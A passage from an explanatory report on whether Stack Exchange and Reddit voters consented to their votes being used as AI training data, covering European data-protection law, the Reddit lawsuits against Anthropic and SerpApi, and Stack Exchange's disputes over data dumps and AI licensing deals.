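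A 1996 EU directive created a separate right for databases. Whoever invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents can stop others from extracting a substantial part of them for 15 years. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2004, in a dispute over horse-racing data, that money spent on creating the data doesn't count. Vote records might still qualify, because voters create the votes and the platform spends money on collecting them. However, only people and companies based in the EU can hold the right, and Stack Exchange and Reddit are American companies. Even if the right did apply, it would belong to the platform, and voters would have no rights under it.

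In practice, whoever holds the record of the votes controls them. Stack Exchange records which account cast each vote and publishes part of that information. Its data dump has one row for every vote, giving its post, type and date, but omits the voter for ordinary up-votes and down-votes. A separate file shows how many votes of each kind every user has cast.

Some votes are still easy to attribute. Only the asker can accept an answer, so an acceptance identifies the asker. On a quiet site, someone could also compare two successive dumps and find that only one member's total of votes cast had risen. Reddit shows a comment's score but not who voted on it.

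Permission to reuse text therefore doesn't settle whether voters agreed to anything. Suppose an answer from 2012 has 40 up-votes. Its author licensed the text to the public under CC BY-SA, so a developer who trains on it can at least point to the author's permission. The 40 voters wrote nothing that the license could cover. Stack Exchange's terms give text, images, source code and product feedback as examples of contributors' content, and don't mention votes. Reddit's definition of content begins with "information", which might include a vote, though few people would read it that way when they vote.

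Stack Exchange voters knew the totals would be public, and long-standing members also knew that the company gave its data away for reuse. It's fair to infer that these members accepted some uses they couldn't foresee, such as a study of how people vote. Training a model to prefer what they preferred is a much bigger step. Anyone who voted before 2021 did so before Anthropic's researchers published their rule for turning votes into scores. If consent means informed agreement to a particular use, those voters can't have consented to this one.

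### Personal data in Europe

European data-protection law comes closer to giving voters rights of their own. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, whether or not it is creative. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are personal data about both the candidate and the examiner, whose opinion they record. By the same reasoning, a vote in Stack Exchange's internal records is personal data about the voter.

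A vote may no longer count as personal data once the voter's identity is removed. In *EDPS v. SRB* (September 2025), the Court held that data with names replaced by codes may be personal for the organisation that can reverse the codes but not for a recipient that can't. A developer who has only the data dump therefore probably holds no personal data about most voters, but does hold personal data about the writers, whose user names come with their posts.

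The GDPR doesn't always require consent. A company may rely on a "legitimate interest" if its aim is lawful, it needs the data to achieve that aim, and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to AI in Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. The Board accepted that a developer can rely on legitimate interest for training. In weighing the developer's interests against those of the people concerned, it asked what people could reasonably expect, given where they had posted, their relationship with the developer and whether they knew their data was public. It added that publishing something online doesn't by itself mean a person expects developers to train on it.

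Under the GDPR, people can object to the processing of their data on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. A successful objection also gives them a right to have the data erased. But if a developer can't tell whose votes it holds, that right is suspended until the voter supplies enough information to identify which votes are theirs.

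Erasure is also harder after training. In the Board's view, a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. The GDPR doesn't apply to the later use of an anonymous model, even if the developer broke the law when training it. If the model is not anonymous and the training was unlawful, regulators can fine the developer or order it to delete the dataset or even the model. A reward model trained on anonymous vote totals would have a good chance of passing the Board's test because it produces scores rather than text.

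Later decisions have mostly favoured developers who give notice. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer association's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The judges accepted Meta's legitimate interest and gave weight to users' opportunity to object beforehand or make their posts private. The following month, guidance from France's regulator, the CNIL, said that developers who rely on legitimate interest should exclude sites that clearly refuse scraping, for example through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages bots may visit. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing legitimate interest for AI development into the GDPR.

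Forum contributors whose data went into training in 2021 had no such notice. They can complain to a regulator or claim compensation for harm in court, but they'd first have to learn that a developer had used their data.

### Reddit v. Anthropic

American contributors have no general data protection law like the GDPR. The best-known US case about their posts was brought by a platform, Reddit, which sued Anthropic in a California state court in San Francisco on June 4, 2025. Reddit alleged that Anthropic deliberately trained on its users' personal data without asking for their consent (O'Brien, 2025, *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude AI*). Anthropic disputed the claims and said it would fight them in court.

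Reddit's complaint cites the 2021 paper in which Anthropic's researchers turned Reddit votes into preference pairs, particularly the paper's list of high-quality subreddits. That research came before Claude, the chatbot Anthropic released in 2023, so Reddit would still have to prove what went into Claude itself. According to The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude*, Reddit also says its servers recorded more than 100,000 visits from Anthropic's bots after a spokesperson said in July 2024 that the bots were avoiding the site. Reddit wants damages for lost licensing revenue, the deletion of models and datasets containing its content, and a ban on the commercial use of models trained on it.

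Reddit made five claims against Anthropic under California law rather than claiming copyright infringement, because its users own the copyrights. Anthropic first responded that these were really copyright claims. Federal copyright law displaces, or "pre-empts", state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit’s AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025) reports that Anthropic moved the case to a federal court on that ground in July 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court (2)* (2025) quotes Anthropic's argument that Reddit had "artfully" pleaded its case in contract and tort because it didn't own what its users wrote. Reddit replied that the case was about its terms and its users' privacy.

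The test for pre-emption has two parts. The state claim must concern the kind of material that copyright covers, and the right it protects must be equivalent to one that copyright protects, such as the right to make copies. A claim does not meet the second part if the plaintiff has to prove an extra element that changes the claim's nature. Judge Trina Thompson found that Reddit's content met the first part but that none of the five claims met the second, and on March 30, 2026 the case went back to the state court. The table gives the reasons, as reported in two law firm summaries, Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026).

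| Claim | What Reddit alleges | Why the judge saw more than copying |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Anthropic broke the User Agreement's ban on commercial scraping | The agreement limits how people may access the site and protects its servers |
| Unjust enrichment | Anthropic profited from Reddit's data without paying | Anthropic allegedly bypassed safeguards and misrepresented its compliance |
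| Trespass to chattels (interference with property) | Anthropic's bots interfered with Reddit's servers | Much the same reasons as for unjust enrichment |
| Interference with contract | Anthropic disrupted Reddit's agreement with its users | That agreement protects users' privacy |
| Unfair competition | Anthropic said that it honoured robots.txt and did not | Reddit must show unlawful, unfair or deceptive conduct |

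The users' position was important to this outcome even though no user is a party. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit’s Bid to Remand Anthropic Scraping Suit Has Tentative Nod* (2026) reports that Thompson, in a tentative order ten days earlier, had already cited the alleged use of personal data without consent as something that set the case apart from copyright. Yet Reddit relies on its User Agreement, and doesn't ask each user, when it licenses their posts to Google or OpenAI. Reddit can say that its licensees have to honour deletions and that scrapers have made no such promise.

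Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that the order decides where the case is heard, not who wins, although parts of it read like findings of fact. For instance, Thompson wrote that the User Agreement binds both companies, but Anthropic had not yet had to answer that allegation on the merits. Its lawyer called the supposed contract "an allegation of a bargain", but agreed at the hearing that the User Agreement allows bots on the site and does not allow scraping.

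An earlier decision from the same federal district went the other way. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (May 2024), the company that runs the social network X sued a firm that scraped public posts and sold the data. X also relied on its terms of service, and it too had left the copyright with its users. Judge William Alsup dismissed the complaint. He reasoned that Congress had left copyright owners to decide who may copy their work, subject to exceptions such as fair use. If X could forbid copying by contract, it would have a private copyright system over posts it didn't own, and could block uses that the law or the users allowed. The claims about access to X's servers failed instead because X hadn't adequately alleged any damage to them.

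The two decisions don't conflict legally because they applied different tests. Thompson asked whether Reddit's claims were equivalent to copyright claims, while Alsup asked whether X's claims would obstruct the copyright system, which a claim can do even if it has an extra element. Anthropic can still raise that objection in state court, and did so in June 2026 in a demurrer, a motion arguing that the complaint would fail even if every alleged fact were true. MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026) quotes the argument that Reddit is asserting rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with" those in the Copyright Act. Anthropic also argues that Reddit has not alleged enough facts to support any valid claim.

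Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on August 12, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller wrote in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (2026) that the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but gave no sign of how he would rule. In late September, Rijo still described the allegations as unanswered on the merits.

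Alsup's reasoning about the posts themselves seems stronger to me, because a Reddit user who wants a developer to have their writing shouldn't need Reddit's permission.

 It has less force against the claims about overloaded servers or false statements, which don't depend on who owns the posts.

### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

In October 2025 Reddit brought a second case, in a federal court in New York, against the AI search company Perplexity and three web data firms, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit could not rely on its User Agreement in the same way, because these companies had allegedly taken its content from Google's search results rather than from Reddit's site. Reddit (2025) accused them of bypassing its defences and Google's on an industrial scale. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) quotes Reddit's estimate that the three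 data firms had opened almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks.

Reddit's main claims rest on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. The technology here is SearchGuard, Google's system for telling human visitors from bots. Perplexity says it indexes content like a search engine and doesn't train chatbots, so the case concerns the retrieval of posts more than their use in training. The case still matters for preference data because the court may decide whether a platform can control copies of its content that appear elsewhere.

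On July 31, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed most of the DMCA claims to proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that the DMCA lets "any person injured" sue, so Reddit didn't have to own the posts. Engelmayer accepted three kinds of injury as plausible. Scraping may have harmed Reddit's copyrights in its own tens of thousands of posts and comments. Reddit may also have lost licensing income and users' trust. Being able to delete posts helps people write candidly about subjects such as addiction, and scraping undermines that ability. The judge also rejected the argument that a barrier can't control access if it lets every human through, and compared SearchGuard to a door that recognises the residents of a house.

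However, Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition as pre-empted by copyright law. Four months earlier, Thompson had let claims with the same names go back to state court. New York and California define these claims differently, but the judges also disagreed about bypassing safeguards. Thompson treated it as an extra element, while Engelmayer held that it did not change the nature of a complaint about copying. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) describes another New York decision that dismissed an unjust-enrichment claim over training. That judge also held that ignoring robots.txt is not circumvention under the DMCA, so a site that wants the DMCA's protection against circumvention needs an actual barrier.

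Judges also disagree about SearchGuard. Eleven days before Engelmayer's ruling, a federal judge in California dismissed Google's own DMCA case against SerpApi. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reports that Google had not shown that copyright owners had authorised the barrier, and that many results pages contained no copyrighted material. The judge allowed Google to amend part of its case. Engelmayer distinguished the decision because Reddit had described the terms of its agreement with Google. Reddit's users gave it the authority to make that agreement through a licence clause in the User Agreement. Most of them never read the clause, which now helps Reddit restrict who can collect their posts.

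SerpApi objects to this, and in August 2026 it filed counterclaims, including an antitrust claim. According to MLex's *SerpApi accuses Reddit of monopolizing users' content in US case* (2026), SerpApi argues that users direct Reddit to distribute their posts freely, and that Reddit has disobeyed them since July 2024 by blocking every search engine except Google so that it can charge for access. SerpApi adds in *Reddit promised its users an open internet then it closed the door* that the agreement with Google is holding back a search engine of its own. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits, reports that Engelmayer has paused the gathering of evidence on the antitrust claim until he decides Reddit's motion to dismiss it.

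SerpApi has a commercial interest in free access, but critics without one make a similar argument. Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt that a victory for Reddit would endanger search engines and archives, which also depend on software that reads public pages. He also objected that a licence to display users' posts doesn't entitle Reddit to sue over them. Engelmayer's reading of the DMCA answers that objection, at least for now, but it increases the risk to search engines and archives, since any site that can tell bots from people could use the same law against an archive. A Reddit spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that the site had always been open to humans and never to bots or scrapers.

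Contributors could reasonably take either side. Some posted to help anyone who searched for the answer, and a closed site defeats that purpose. Others would rather Reddit controlled the copies than no one did. Nathan Barksdale, Perplexity's head of legal, spoke as a Reddit user when he objected to Reddit's pursuit of profit. He said, "That's not necessarily the rights that I provided," although the User Agreement suggests that he did provide them.

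### When contributors sue for themselves

In November 2022, a group of programmers sued OpenAI, Microsoft and Microsoft's code-sharing site, GitHub, in *Doe v. GitHub*. The companies had used public code from the site to build Copilot, an assistant that writes software. The programmers had published their code under open-source licences, which typically require credit, as CC BY-SA does, and they complained that Copilot reproduced code without crediting its authors.

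The programmers' most valuable claim relied on a DMCA provision that forbids removing an author's name or licence terms from a work. Each violation carries damages of $2,500 to $25,000, without proof of loss. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed this claim in 2024 because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. He allowed a claim for breach of the open-source licences to continue. A federal appeals court then agreed to consider whether the law requires an identical copy.

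If the claim requires exact copying, it is of little use against a model that learns from many people and seldom repeats any of them exactly. Writers on Stack Exchange would face the same problem. Voters would be worse off, because they have no licence to enforce and no name that a developer could remove from their work.

Contributors have had more success where they own the works and a developer allegedly bypassed technical protections to get them. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that a California federal judge let video makers proceed with a suit against ByteDance over millions of YouTube videos allegedly scraped to train AI. The judge found it plausible that ByteDance had circumvented some of YouTube's protections. Reddit users might be able to bring a similar case over their posts.

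### Who would receive the money?

Any damages Reddit wins from Anthropic or Perplexity will go to Reddit. It measures its loss by the licence fees it would have charged, and its users have licensed their content to it royalty-free. The User Agreement doesn't oblige Reddit to share fees or damages with them. In *Doe v. GitHub*, by contrast, the programmers sued on behalf of a proposed class, so any damages would go to contributors after legal costs.

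Voters might claim unjust enrichment, arguing that a developer gained from their judgments without paying, but pre-emption by federal copyright law would probably be an obstacle. US appeals courts have held that copyright law can displace state claims even over material that copyright doesn't protect, such as facts and ideas within a larger work. If a court treated votes as part of the threads they belong to, voters could lose their state claim even though they had no copyright to rely on.

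Reddit has demanded that Anthropic delete models trained on Reddit content. Deletion would affect contributors more directly than damages would, because it might remove their judgments from use. But Reddit could drop the demand in exchange for a licence fee without asking the people who voted.

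## What happened at Stack Exchange?

Contributors to Stack Exchange had better reason than Reddit's users to expect a say in deals over their content, because the network's founders had chosen an open licence and promised to keep a copy of everything outside the company's control. In 2023 and 2024 the company, called Stack Overflow after its largest site, began selling AI developers access to that content and made the free copy harder to get. Contributors protested with down-votes, a strike and sabotage. They got the free copy back once, but the deals went ahead.

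### The promise of an open archive

Stack Overflow had its Creative Commons licence before its site existed, according to *The data dump diversion*, an account of the events of 2023 by a former database engineer at the company who uses the pseudonym AMtwo. The licence, CC BY-SA, let anyone reuse the posts, so members who fell out with the company could take the content and start again elsewhere, but only if someone else held a copy. Every quarter the company uploaded its data dump to the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, where anyone could download it without an account. AMtwo says the founders had promised this third-party archive so that access would stay open.

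The company had tried to change the terms before. Archive Team's *Stack Exchange*, a page by a group that tracks the preservation of websites, describes a 2015 plan to release code from posts under the MIT licence, which has no share-alike condition. After contributors objected, the company added an attribution requirement, then shelved the plan.

The next change came in May 2018, when the company's terms of service switched from version 3.0 of CC BY-SA to version 4.0. The company didn't announce this until September 2019, and until then the footer of every page still named the old version. Contributors disputed whether the company could move existing posts to a licence their authors had not chosen. Older posts have kept their original versions. The two versions differ little in what they mean for AI training, but for 16 months people posted under terms that the site misstated.

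### The dump stops and the moderators strike

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and members soon began posting its answers as their own. Stack Overflow temporarily banned these answers. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026), a University of Galway study, reports that members approved of the ban by a net 5,249 votes, the highest score ever recorded on Meta Stack Exchange, where they discuss how the network is run.

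The company was also worried about where chatbots got their knowledge. On March 28, 2023, its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told AMtwo to switch off the upload to the Internet Archive. In the transcript the engineer later published, Chandrasekar asks whether the company knows who downloads the data and learns it doesn't. The engineer warned that someone would notice a missing dump and recommended telling members first. The company told nobody outside, and in May it laid off 58 people, including the engineer.

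In April, Chandrasekar told *Wired* that AI developers should compensate community platforms, which could then reinvest in their communities. Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice president of community, told members that developers were denying them attribution and that they should at least benefit financially. A good objection in *The data dump diversion* is that the licence entitles authors to credit, which a payment to the company doesn't give them.

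The strike began in June over a different matter. Without consulting moderators, who are volunteers elected by each site's members, the company had told them to stop removing most posts they suspected of being AI-written. Moderators announced in an open letter that they would no longer close questions or deal with posts that members had flagged. DevClass (2023) reported that 113 of the network's 538 moderators had signed in the early days, and Scholtz and colleagues later counted 125 signatures. The number of questions closed on Stack Overflow fell noticeably.

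On June 7 a member pointed out that the quarterly dump was missing. Two days later the laid-off engineer said the company had stopped it in March, well before the strike. The company's chief technology officer, Jody Bailey, confirmed this and said the aim was to protect the data from misuse by AI developers until the company could put "guardrails" in place. Striking moderators then added the dump's return to their demands. They argued that people had contributed on the understanding that the content would be freely available to anyone seeking knowledge.

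The company gave way within days, on June 14 according to Archive Team. Beaudette said the company had only ever intended a pause. AMtwo disputes this and believes the leadership had hoped to end the dump for good, but the engineer's own transcript fits Beaudette's version quite well. In it, Chandrasekar asks how quickly the company could restore the link and orders it disabled "for now". The transcript includes no date for restoring the link. The strikers may not deserve all the credit for the reversal. According to *The data dump diversion*, the company's engineers, most of whom had also learned of the halt from Meta, did much to bring it about.

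Jeff Atwood, a co-founder, welcomed the decision and called Creative Commons "part of our contract with the community". Beaudette promised that future guardrails would apply to large AI companies, and said the company had no intention of restricting or charging members and other responsible users.

The strike lasted until August. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) records that, after negotiations, the company agreed to let moderators remove AI-written posts again. Moderators had leverage over this policy because the company needed their unpaid work every day. They had much less over the old posts and votes, which the company already held.

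Members could also leave. Several years before the strike, former Stack Exchange moderators and others had set up Codidact, a question-and-answer site owned by a nonprofit foundation. DevClass noted new interest in it during the strike. The open licence let people copy their old answers there, but they couldn't take the readers and voters with them, and Codidact had little traffic.

### What the company sells

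Stack Overflow announced a partnership with Google in February 2024 and another with OpenAI on May 6. Both use OverflowAPI, a paid subscription that gives developers the network's public content and continuing updates. Stack Overflow's sales page, *Improve the performance of AI models & products*, offers more than 58 million questions and answers "with feedback signals from users and moderators".

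The page doesn't list these signals, but the obvious ones from users are up-votes, down-votes and accepted answers. Moderators might supply closures and deletions. The OpenAI announcement, Stack Overflow (2024), says OpenAI will improve its models using "enhanced content and feedback" from the community. So Stack Overflow was selling and advertising judgments as well as text. Neither document establishes that OpenAI or Google has trained a reward model on the votes.

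Stack Overflow reports tests on 1,000 technical questions to show that its data improves models. A 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, an open model, gave "perfect" answers to 55.3% of the questions after training on Stack Overflow data, compared with 37.4% for a version trained on other code. The test set came partly from Stack Exchange, which gives an advantage to a model trained on the same network. The tests also don't separate the benefit of the votes from that of the text.

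The company promised attribution in return. Under the OpenAI deal, ChatGPT was to show technical knowledge from Stack Overflow with credit "to the Stack Overflow community". This is weaker than what the licence requires, which is that anyone who shares an answer credits the person who wrote it. The first integrations were due by the middle of 2024, but there is no good public evidence of how often ChatGPT has since credited the site or its authors. Links are practical only when a chatbot looks up a particular answer, and they can't acknowledge the thousands of answers that shaped the model's general ability. The promise also didn't mention voters.

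According to Stack Overflow's *Ongoing community data protection*, the company's contracts include an unusual requirement that partners who lose access to the data retrain their models without it. A contributor who regrets an answer can't require a model to be retrained without that answer. The contracts are private, so outsiders can't check how the clause works or whether the company has ever enforced it.

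### Deleting answers in protest

Members can't freely delete their answers, so some responded to the OpenAI announcement by replacing the text with protest messages or gibberish. Others changed their user names to say that they no longer fed AI. In ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*, one member described replacing their highest-rated answers. Within an hour, moderators had restored the text and suspended the account for seven days. Scholtz and colleagues found a spike in such restorations around the time of the announcement, but they can't say how many reversed protest edits.

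According to a screenshot of an email to one protester, the posts were restored because a post, once published, becomes part of the "collective efforts" of everyone who has contributed to it. ITPro could not confirm that the email was genuine, but the stated reason matches the irrevocable licence in the terms of service.

The rule is sensible because other members may have corrected an answer, commented on it and voted for it, and readers with the same problem still need it. But the company treated a post as collective property when its author wanted to delete it, then sold access to the post without asking the author or the community.

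The edits had little chance of withdrawing posts from AI training, because the company had uploaded a full dump to the Internet Archive in April, a month before the OpenAI announcement, and the site kept earlier versions of edited posts. They could have done more damage as sabotage. Votes stay with a post when its text changes, so a developer who collected a page before the original text was restored could have produced a preference pair in which gibberish ranked above a working answer. The quick restorations protected both readers and OpenAI's training data.

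### The dump moves behind a login

On July 12, 2024, the company announced that it would stop uploading the dump to the Internet Archive. Members would instead download it from their account settings, after confirming that they wanted the file for their own use and for projects that don't include training a large language model. heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* (2024) reports that anyone who passes the file on for such training can lose access to future dumps.

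The first version of the condition was stricter. In *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process*, a record of members' comments from the first few days, one member quotes a promise not to transfer the file to others without the company's permission. The wording that heise printed after an update two weeks later omits this promise, so the company seems to have relaxed the condition.

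Critics said the new arrangement broke the CC BY-SA licence, which forbids people who pass on the material from adding restrictions. The company's separate licence from contributors may still allow it to set conditions on its own downloads. AMtwo replies that the terms of service themselves put the dump under CC BY-SA. The only penalty for breaking the conditions is losing future downloads, which would matter little to a developer that already has the file.

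The practical objections are stronger. Each site's dump now had its own download form, and one member calculated that the maintainer of SEqlite, which republishes the whole network as ready-made databases, would need to fill in 364. Beaudette said such projects were welcome to keep getting the dumps, and that the company wouldn't refuse them because of what a later user might do. But the company switched off the old uploads before the new system was ready, so the July dump didn't appear on time. According to AMtwo, the company also never ran the survey of dump users it had promised in 2023.

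The archive survived. The engineer had predicted that someone would keep uploading the dumps to the Internet Archive, and in December a contributor remarked that people were still doing so. But volunteers now keep the promise, so the outside copy depends on their willingness to fetch the dumps and the company's willingness to let them.

### Blocking the crawlers

In early December 2024, elo, the company's director of reliability engineering, announced a change to the network's robots.txt file. The file had previously listed specific bots to exclude. From December 10, it would exclude all bots except those on a list of verified bots kept by Cloudflare, a company that many websites use to manage their traffic.

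The company said it made the change because scraping had increased by a million requests a day over the past year and developers were training on the content without credit or benefit to the communities. A staff member reported that Stack Overflow received about 3.88 million requests in a single hour, 984,000 of them from bots that Cloudflare had not verified. elo also insisted that the change was not meant to help sales.

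Contributors pointed out that dishonest scrapers ignore robots.txt, while small search engines with honest bots would obey it and stop crawling the site. They also doubted that all the unverified bots were abusive, and one complained that the company had never asked contributors whether they wanted to block AI training. Staff compared the file to a "no solicitation" sign, which doesn't stop a salesman but leaves him no excuse. Their argument is stronger now, at least in Europe, because France's data-protection regulator now expects some developers to respect such files.

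### Who was free-riding?

The company defends all these restrictions by arguing that AI developers were taking without giving back. It says they trained on the content for free and their chatbots then answered the questions that used to bring people to the site, while the company was left to pay for the servers. In *Ongoing community data protection*, it says that developers should get more access the more they contribute, that licensing revenue goes into the platform and tools members use, and that academic research and archiving should not suffer.

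Critics complain that the company does the same thing to contributors that AI developers do, though they don't usually defend the developers. A long-standing member quoted by heise observed that the company was still selling the data for generative AI and just didn't want AI companies to get it for free. The July condition supports this reading. It forbids unpaid training by anyone who downloads the dump, including a university group that would publish its model, while paying customers may train commercial models. Open research on reward models, such as the Qwen team's work on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, needs the kind of use that the condition forbids.

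Both sides are right about who was free-riding. The company had to pay for a service that others were exploiting, and the site can't help anyone if it runs out of money. That justifies charging developers, but it doesn't explain why the company alone should decide who may train on the content, or on what terms.

### What contributors said about the deals

The fullest study of the reaction is by Scholtz and colleagues, who observed the community from April 2023 to July 2025. They focused on four announcements, all of which members voted down, and on the 328 posts members wrote in response.

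| Announcement | Views | Net votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 developer survey | 13,306 | −131 |
| ChatGPT integration | 23,820 | −216 |
| Google partnership | 25,520 | −459 |
| OpenAI partnership | 56,117 | −1,065 |

The scores are more striking because down-voting requires 125 reputation points and up-voting only 15, so more people could approve than disapprove. Even so, most people who opened the announcements must not have voted, since the net score for the OpenAI deal is only about 2% of its views.

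The researchers then closely read 81 of the responses, all from members with more than 1,000 reputation points, who make up about 9% of active users. They sorted the complaints into five themes: attribution, compensation, autonomy, trust and representation. Reactions were 98% negative on attribution and 99% negative on compensation. Several writers felt they were improving a data set for Google without pay. On autonomy, which covered consent and control, 84% of votes expressed negative attitudes. Contributors said nobody had asked them, and some wanted a way to opt out.

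Members accused the company of wording its developer survey to produce favourable answers about AI and then citing the results to justify its plans. A survey could have been an easy way to find out what contributors wanted, but these members no longer trusted the company to run one.

These percentages describe people who were engaged enough to write on Meta and experienced enough to pass the threshold. People who didn't mind the deals had little reason to write. A comment that started with a few up-votes may also have attracted more, as comments elsewhere do. So although the study is good evidence of what established contributors objected to, it is poor evidence of how many contributors objected. Scholtz and colleagues also say they can't infer causes, although they suggest that a "mass exit" of contributors accompanied the dispute.

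### Why the questions stopped

People did leave. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the monthly number of new questions on Stack Overflow, using data from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the network's database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
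| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The September figure is less than 0.5 per cent of the peak. The counts change over time because the tool leaves out deleted questions. The July count in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) had shrunk to 1,175 by late October. Questions from 2014 have had much longer to be deleted, so the true fall is probably even steeper.

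Nearly half of the decline from the peak came before ChatGPT and the disputes over AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to 2014, when moderators became more efficient at closing questions and removing poor ones. The author stopped asking questions because the site felt unwelcoming. This may explain the slow decline but not the sudden one that followed.

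The best evidence on the sudden decline comes from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They compared Stack Overflow with four sites where ChatGPT was a poor substitute. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users could not officially get ChatGPT. The other two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT then did badly. The model was

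$$\log(\text{Posts}_{p,t}) = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \beta\,\text{Treated}_{p,t} + \varepsilon_{p,t}$$

where $\text{Posts}_{p,t}$ is the number of questions and answers on site $p$ in week $t$. The term $\alpha_p$ allows for each site's usual level of activity, $\lambda_t$ for anything that affected all the sites in the same week, and $\varepsilon_{p,t}$ for chance. $\text{Treated}$ equals 1 only for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, so $\beta$ measures how far Stack Overflow fell behind the others.

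Over the following six months, Stack Overflow's activity averaged 15% lower than expected from the comparison, and it was 25% lower by the end. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat 25% as a minimum estimate of ChatGPT's effect, since some people on the other sites must have used ChatGPT too. The fall was larger for the most popular programming languages, for which ChatGPT had the most training data. New and expert users cut back by similar amounts, and votes on posts hardly changed, so the decline was not limited to bad posts.

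The study's data end in May 2023, before the strike, before members knew about the missing dump, and long before the Google and OpenAI deals, so anger over these events can't have caused the 25% fall. The company likewise attributed a drop of about 14% in traffic that April mainly to developers trying GPT-4 (Stack Overflow, 2023).

The kinds of questions that disappeared also suggest substitution, since someone boycotting the company would have no reason to withhold only the easy ones. Neha Sharma and Simin Li found that the fall was concentrated in common questions, and that novel ones made up 40.9% of posts seven months after ChatGPT's release, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders*. *Stack Overflow is not dead yet* similarly reports that questions became longer and harder.

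Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found no comparable decline in Reddit's developer communities. They suggest that social ties protect a forum from AI. A chatbot can more easily replace a forum for people who want answers than for people who want company.

The number of questions is a poor measure of lost trust, however, because most of the people who ask are not the people who answer, vote and moderate. A 2026 study by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months, according to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026). Less established members tended to leave first, but after 2022 departures sped up only among high-reputation members.

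Ching's explanation is "signal compression". A good answer used to show that its author knew the subject, and reputation points rewarded that. Once anyone can produce a competent answer with a chatbot, answering well earns experts less recognition, so they stop. This differs from using a chatbot instead of the site and from losing trust in the company, but the dates when people left can't distinguish these motives. An expert might equally have left because of how the company treated moderators, or because there were fewer questions to answer.

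A study of seven Stack Exchange sites by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University found a different pattern. According to SmarterArticles' account of the work, *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026), the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half on the sites where AI answers best, while the committed regulars hardly changed. The two studies cover different sites and measure different things, so both could be right. Together they don't settle whether the network is mainly losing its experts or failing to replace them.

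Chatbots probably account for most of the drop in questions. Lost trust is more likely to have mattered among the much smaller group who answered questions and moderated, though nobody has yet measured its effect separately. Treating contributors better might have kept more of that group, but it would not have brought back people who no longer needed to ask.

The company denies that it is dying. On October 29, 2026, its senior vice president of community argued that people had mistaken a change in how developers reach knowledge for the loss of that knowledge (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). In the company's latest survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking harder ones and using the site to check AI's answers. The company now gets part of its revenue from tools for businesses, and it has launched a trial service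 where AI agents share knowledge and verify one another's solutions.

The reply also lists training AI models among the uses that keep the site's "human-validated content" valuable. Much of that validation must date from before 2023, because members have had few new questions and answers to judge since then.

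## What happened at Reddit?

Reddit, unlike Stack Overflow, still collects fresh judgments every day. By the autumn of 2026 it held more than 27 billion posts and comments. Jen Wong, its chief operating officer, called the site "a collection of human experiences and preferences" and doubted that anything comparable existed, according to Fischer's *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (2026). Reddit's members license their posts to the company, not to the public. Moderators, researchers and archivists therefore depended on the company for access, and from 2023 it withdrew most of that access.

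### Charging for the API

For years, outside software could read Reddit for free through its API. Many members used third-party phone apps, and moderators ran bots that removed spam. Pushshift, an independent archive, copied new posts and comments as they appeared, and researchers usually used it to get a subreddit's history.

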